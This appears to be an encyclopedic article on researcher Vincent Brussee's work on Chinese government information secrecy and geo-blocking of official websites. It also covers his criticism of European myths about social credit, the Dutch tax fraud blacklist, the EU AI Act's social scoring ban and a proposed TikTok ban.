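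To learn which kinds of documents officials withhold, Brussee collected the titles of unpublished documents mentioned in published ones. Officials were more likely to release policies that affect daily life, such as education and the environment, and less likely to release those on security, party affairs, internal procedures, and science and technology. They never released the 14th Five-Year Plan for science, technology and innovation, though local documents confirm that it exists. He attributes the secrecy mainly to competition with the United States, noting that an earlier industrial plan, Made in China 2025, had alarmed foreign governments.

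Some documents also disappear after publication. Brussee sampled more than 4,000 links from 2021 and found that 80.2 per cent still worked two years later. About 10 per cent were on sites that would not load, and 7.7 per cent had broken when a website changed. Officials had deliberately removed only about 1.9 per cent. One ministry's website redesign removed an archive that included some of the first local plans for the Social Credit System, the kind of source his earlier work relied on. The motive was clearer in other cases, such as when local authorities took down documents that allowed them to blacklist people for missing Covid tests.

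The MERICS report with von Carnap also documents a 63 per cent fall in the publication of court cases between 2020 and 2022. At least three local governments in Xinjiang removed reports containing population data, then put them back without the sensitive parts. The report describes this as tighter curation and does not predict that China will close completely, because officials need citizens and companies to know the rules. Brussee told the MERICS podcast that "geopolitics is a big factor" but that many of the causes lay in how the Chinese political system works.

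He advises researchers to distrust statistical conclusions drawn from pre-2008 documents, to choose types of document that officials publish consistently, and to check their results against qualitative research. He also wants scholars to save copies and build archives outside China, a need his database, Reading China Better, partly meets. Messingschlager (2026), in *Conditional Access and Epistemic Resilience in European China Studies*, uses Brussee's findings to argue that researchers should disclose the restrictions they worked under and what their data leave out.

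### Websites that do not open abroad

China's Great Firewall stops people in the country from visiting many foreign websites. Brussee uses the term "Reverse Great Firewall" for the practices by which Chinese government bodies keep foreign users from information hosted in China, even when it is public there. The main one is geo-blocking, which means refusing access based on the country a visitor connects from.

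Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, tested all 13,508 websites in China's official register of government sites in November 2025. He sent requests through home internet connections in 14 places, trying each site up to three times from each place and waiting 15 seconds for a response. The places, which the article calls countries, include Hong Kong, Taiwan and Shanghai, with Shanghai serving as the point of comparison.

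From Shanghai, 91.3 per cent of the sites opened normally. About 65 per cent opened from Hong Kong and Taiwan, and fewer than half from any other location, with the Netherlands lowest at 46.7 per cent. Some of the sites that failed to open elsewhere also failed in Shanghai.

Deliberate blocking accounts for a fairly small part of this. Between 5.5 and 7 per cent of sites returned a message refusing access. Another 2.8 per cent were unreachable because their administrators had set them up so that only servers in China could look up their addresses. Together these made up 8.3 per cent of sites, or 1,125, when tested from the United States.

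Brussee's headline figure of about 10 per cent is an estimate. Around 39 per cent of requests from the United States timed out, and some of those sites might have refused access if the request had reached them. To account for this, he applied the 5.6 per cent refusal rate to that group, which raised the total by about 2.2 points to 10.5 per cent. But 5.6 per cent is the rate among all the sites, including those that timed out. The rate among the 61 per cent that did not time out was about 9 per cent, and using it would bring the total to almost 12 per cent. Both estimates assume that sites with poor connections block foreigners as often as the rest do.

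Poor networks seem to have caused most of the time-outs. Brussee traced one request from the Netherlands to a department in Shaanxi province. It entered China quickly, passed back and forth between Huizhou, Beijing and Taiyuan, and never arrived. Time-outs were more common far from the main internet gateways in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. They were not more common in Xinjiang or Tibet, where one would expect a policy of secrecy to show up first. Officials may still bear some responsibility, because Beijing checks how fast their sites load inside China but not whether they load abroad.

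Brussee traces the deliberate blocking to how Beijing supervises these sites. Chinese officials treat political embarrassment and leaked secrets, as well as hacking, as cybersecurity problems. In 2022 the State Council warned that outsiders could combine harmless pieces of public information to uncover a secret. It also inspects government websites every year, and a leak or a serious public scandal means automatic failure, which can hurt an official's chances of promotion. Local officials are largely left to choose their own protective measures. They cannot easily require a Chinese phone number, as private databases do, because government information has to be open to all citizens. Blocking foreign visitors is an easy precaution that doesn't lower their inspection scores.

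The blocking is uneven, which supports this account, because a single detailed national order would be unlikely to produce so much variation. Anhui province has consistently blocked foreign visitors since October 2022 and Henan does so on a large scale, while most provinces have only scattered cases. Many cities in those two provinces do the same, but cities can apply to run their own web infrastructure, and some still admit foreign visitors. Jiangxi blocked access to its provincial sites in early 2025 and later lifted the block, though five of its cities kept theirs. The national legislature blocked foreign visitors for three days in May 2024 and then stopped. About a third of the sites that block the rest of the world still admit visitors from Hong Kong and Taiwan.

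However, they might have produced it in response to quiet encouragement from Beijing. Brussee notes that no public Chinese document mentions geo-blocking, but his missingness study also found that security documents are among the least likely to be published. He accepts that the government would be unlikely to announce such a strategy, and he calls his evidence on motive circumstantial. A few sites display a reason for the block. One in Zhejiang shows foreign visitors a message that their address was blocked because of a "suspected attack", and the message appeared even for addresses that had never contacted the site before.

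A single round of tests also cannot show whether access is getting worse. Archived copies of the blocked sites suggest that the blocking began in the early 2020s. An earlier MERICS test found about 26 per cent of sites unavailable from abroad, but its selection of sites was small and unsystematic, so the increase to more than half does not establish a trend. China announced plans for new internet gateways in July 2024. If foreign access improves when they open, that will be good evidence that the time-outs were a network problem, but the gateways will not help foreign visitors reach Anhui's websites.

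## His part in the European debate on social scoring and Chinese technology

Brussee's work on social credit is partly a criticism of how Europeans talk about China. He opened his MERICS comment of 11 February 2022 with remarks from European parliamentary debates and online commentaries. These included a warning that people whose score dropped to 950 would face re-education and a description of social credit as "the beginning of slavery". He wrote that people often use the system merely as a metaphor for a technological threat at home or a high-tech dystopia in China. He thought many of them must have been puzzled when China itself pledged to ban AI social scoring.

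The social credit metaphor can be applied to countries other than China. In a later debate on the digital euro, the Dutch MEP Marcel de Graaff warned of "a form of a social credit system like in Canada", whose government had frozen protesters' bank accounts, according to True North's *Dutch MEP compares Trudeau freezing bank accounts to "social credit system"*.

In a June 2023 interview in MERICS's *China Essentials*, Brussee gave two examples of how facts become exaggerated as they are repeated. When people defy a court order to repay a loan, Chinese courts bar them from high-speed trains, which judges consider an unnecessary luxury. Some observers described this as a ban on all train travel. In the other example, the head of a technology company once suggested that gamers might count as less trustworthy, and foreign observers said China was banning video games.

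### What he thinks the metaphor hides

Brussee thinks talk of an imaginary score distracts people from the real surveillance in China and from threats in their own countries.

In *China's digital paradox*, Brussee explains why surveillance projects advance faster than social credit. His example is Project Sharp Eyes, which aims to cover key public spaces in Chinese cities completely with video cameras. Chinese authorities adopt a technology quickly when they see a threat to the regime's stability, when the system has few things to track, and when few regions and departments have to cooperate. A surveillance project with one political purpose and a small group of users meets these conditions far better than social credit does. The clumsiness of social credit is therefore a poor guide to how well the Chinese police use technology.

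Brussee does not measure how much attention the myth takes away from real surveillance. European governments were still able to act on Xinjiang while belief in the score was widespread, since the EU imposed sanctions over human rights there in March 2021.

In 2023 Brussee named a fraud blacklist kept by the tax authority in his own country, the Netherlands, as a European failure that the social credit metaphor hides. His 2022 comment had not given an example. He told MERICS that the Dutch scandal was in some respects closer to the mythical social credit system than China's actual system is.

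### The Dutch fraud blacklist

From 2014, the Dutch tax office kept a secret list of possible fraudsters, the FSV, which replaced one it had kept since 2001. Officials could add people on suspicion alone, without telling them (DutchNews.nl, 2022). They used information from the tax office's own systems, other public authorities and third parties. The news organisations RTL Nieuws and Trouw revealed the list in 2020, and the tax office stopped using it that year.

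The Dutch data protection authority found the list illegal and in April 2022 fined the tax office 3.7 million euros. The list had included 270,000 people, according to DutchNews.nl, and the authority's chairman said officials had often wrongly labelled people as fraudsters. Nationality and appearance counted as risk factors, so people with Turkish, Moroccan or Eastern European nationality faced extra checks. Brussee put the number of wrongly targeted citizens at "tens of thousands" in his 9DASHLINE interview.

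The blacklist included some of the parents from the better-known childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax office wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and demanded their benefits back. Many other people were on the list too. Brussee mentioned both risk algorithms and blacklists in his description to MERICS, and he seems to have combined the two cases.

His comparison is strongest on secrecy and suspicion, where the Dutch list does look more like the myth than the Chinese system does. The Dutch officials listed people secretly, without proof, and partly because of who they were. In the Chinese model cities, most people on the blacklists had disobeyed a court order, and much of the system's information is public.

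The Dutch tax office's list looks narrower than the mythical version of China's social credit system, because it concerned suspected fraud and did not rate a person's whole behaviour. People in the Netherlands also had better remedies, though these took years to have any effect. Journalists exposed the list, a regulator punished the tax office, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, ruled that a man who was denied compensation could challenge the denial. Brussee allows for this difference. He told MERICS that such tools already worsen inequality and racial prejudice in Western countries, and that when a more restrictive government fails to set limits, officials abuse them.

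The claim that the Chinese metaphor kept Europeans from noticing such failures is harder to support. Less than seven weeks after Brussee's 2022 comment, Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch state secretary for digitalisation, spoke in Brussels about the EU's planned law on AI. She said the proposal could be improved, "especially with the Dutch childcare benefits case in mind" (Van Huffelen, 2022, *Toespraak Alexandra van Huffelen, 30 maart 2022, Brussel*). She blamed that case partly on discriminatory assumptions in the tax office's risk assessment and a biased algorithm. Brussee's complaint fits the speeches he quotes better than it fits her speech.

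### What the EU banned

The EU's AI Act has prohibited certain kinds of social scoring since 2 February 2025. The ban covers selling or using an AI system that evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies only if the resulting score leads to at least one of two kinds of bad treatment:

- treatment in a setting unrelated to the one where the data came from
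- treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did

Two days later the Commission published guidelines on the Act's bans. They are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The Commission explains in the guidelines that a score can be a number, a ranking or a label, and that the ban on social scoring applies to companies as well as public authorities. The ban can still apply when a human shares in the decision, provided the AI's output plays a sufficiently important part. Ordinary credit scoring remains legal if the lender uses relevant financial data and follows consumer law.

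Several of the Commission's examples resemble cases already described. In one, which is close to the real scheme in Meritown, a municipality scores residents' trustworthiness and withdraws benefits from those who volunteer too little, return library books late or put their rubbish out on the wrong day. In another, a tax authority uses low income and dual nationality to look for child benefit fraud, and a footnote cites the Dutch scandal. The Commission also says the ban may cover rewards, because favouring some people means treating others less well. Brussee is less concerned about rewards and compares China's surviving city schemes to airline loyalty programmes.

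Much of China's Social Credit System would probably fall outside the European ban. The ban does not cover most scoring of companies, the system's main target. It also applies only to AI, whereas Brussee describes social credit as almost entirely the work of people using simple digital tools.

The Dutch blacklist might have fallen outside the AI Act for the same reason, since a register of officials' suspicions need not involve AI. The Future of Privacy Forum points out in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that the Dutch authorities dealt with the blacklist under data protection and administrative law.

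This supports Brussee's view of what Europe should do. He told 9DASHLINE that good regulation of AI is necessary, but that the solution "should begin with safeguards that apply irrespective of the technological nature". He wants transparency and accountability in any complex system, whether it runs on an algorithm or a list. However, Europe's data protection law already contained such a safeguard, and the Dutch tax office broke it for years, so general rules do little good unless someone checks that officials follow them.

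There is also a good case for a specific ban, because it applies as soon as a company puts a scoring system on the market, and regulators do not have to wait until the system has hurt someone. If they investigate, the companies or authorities responsible have to show that their system is legitimate. Adam Knight, who wrote the Leiden thesis on social credit, welcomed the ban in an interview with SWI swissinfo.ch as a clear statement that social scoring is incompatible with European values. He also warned of "automated discrimination", which can happen even when nobody is watching a particular person.

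The ban's effect will depend on enforcement. Regulators have to decide case by case whether data are unrelated or a penalty is disproportionate, and by mid-2026 the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no action over social scoring. The Forum dated the enforcement rules to August 2025, but the Commission announced on 31 July 2026 that enforcement of the bans would begin on 2 August, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Amendments to the Act have since delayed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, but the European Commission's *AI Act* still lists social scoring as a banned practice.

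### Whether China inspired the ban, and whether that matters

The Commission's original proposal would have banned "AI-based social scoring for general purposes done by public authorities". Brussee wrote that it "appeared inspired" by Western depictions of social credit. His guess is reasonable, because people believed China had a general-purpose score issued by the state, but he cites no Commission document to support it.

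The later guidelines do not settle the question. Their chapter on social scoring never names China, and its real cases come from the Netherlands, Germany and Poland. The Polish government dropped a system for profiling unemployed people after it was ruled unconstitutional. One invented example, in which a government rates citizens on their social lives, their shopping and whether they pay bills on time, closely matches the popular picture of China. But the Commission published the guidelines years after the proposal, so they are weak evidence of what it had in mind when it wrote the proposal.

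The ban can be sound even if the Commission did misread China. The reasons for it are that scoring can lead to discrimination, exclude people from services and punish them for unrelated things. The Dutch benefits scandal shows that these dangers exist in Europe, and Meritown shows that a city can build a compulsory score. Legislators also dropped the words "for general purposes" and the limit to public authorities from the final text. If they had kept both, the ban would have been much closer to the imagined Chinese system and less useful against European ones.

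### The TikTok article

Brussee also argued against a European ban on TikTok, a Chinese app that Europeans actually use. On 20 March 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant published his opinion article *Een Europees verbod gaat de problemen met TikTok niet oplossen* ("A European ban is not going to solve the problems with TikTok"), which Leiden University lists among his publications.

DataEthics.eu, a European data ethics group, makes a similar argument in *Should TikTok Be Banned in the EU?*. It calls for enforcing existing law against every service that harvests data, along with independent audits and a ban on detailed profiling. It also notes that China does not need TikTok to collect Europeans' data because it can buy the data.

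Supporters of a ban also worry about who might control what users see. Scott Galloway, a professor at New York University, called it "insane" to permit TikTok in Europe and described the app as "a national defence threat", according to The Next Web. He pointed to its alleged links with the Chinese government and the power of its recommendation system. TikTok denies that the Communist Party influences its content. Unlike stricter privacy rules for all apps, a ban would remove this concern.

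A narrower option is to restrict only the government's use of TikTok. Meiring (2023) reports in *Dutch MPs in favour of banning TikTok from government devices* that a Dutch government communications service advised central government in September 2022 to suspend its use of the app until TikTok changed its data protection policy. A rule for officials' phones reduces the risk to the state and leaves the public free to use the app, but it doesn't change what the public sees there.

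### How much influence he has had

Brussee was one of several people correcting the popular account of China's social credit score. He wrote his best-known research, the 2021 report, with Katja Drinhausen, its first author. Rogier Creemers had already made many of the same points. In *How Orwellian Is China's Social Credit System?*, Creemers wrote that social credit "never was one integrated, centralized system" and was far from China's most worrying use of technology. He also observed that the more tasks a government information system has, the worse it does each one, which is close to Brussee's later argument about "dumb data". He concluded that whether such systems appear in Europe is a matter for European politics.

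Jeremy Daum, a legal scholar at Yale, worked to correct the same misconceptions. In an endorsement of Brussee's book, he credited Brussee's writing with helping "to dispel the fog of misinformation" in popular media. Endorsements are meant to sell books, but Daum knows the subject well. A contribution to a debate on Verfassungsblog, a blog about constitutional law, warned against using China only as a foil for fears about technology. In Table.Media's *Some things can also be found in a very similar form* (2024), Marianne von Blomberg, who reviewed Brussee's book, also said that European authorities have some practices very similar to China's.

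Dozens of international news outlets have featured Brussee's analyses, according to his LeidenAsiaCentre profile. But people who use his research do not always give up the older picture of social credit. DataEthics.eu summarised the 2021 report at length, including its low user numbers for the city point schemes, yet still wrote of a "data dictatorship" that defines good and bad behaviour.

Policy organisations have also used the research, with equally mixed results. In *China's Social Credit System*, an essay for the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, a German political foundation, Timo Daum relied on a recent MERICS study to say that no nationwide surveillance system of this kind exists, though he did not name Brussee. He also wrote that in 2014 China announced a score for every citizen by 2020, which political loyalty would affect. The human rights organisation GHRD (2024) still repeated the older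 picture, writing that China assigns individuals and businesses credit scores based on their behaviour, including their social conduct.

Brussee's work has no documented effect on any law or government decision. The British Foreign Office paid for the research behind the 2021 report, but there is no evidence that it changed any policy as a result. EU legislators widened the social scoring ban after he criticised the picture of China behind the proposal, but there is no evidence that he influenced them.
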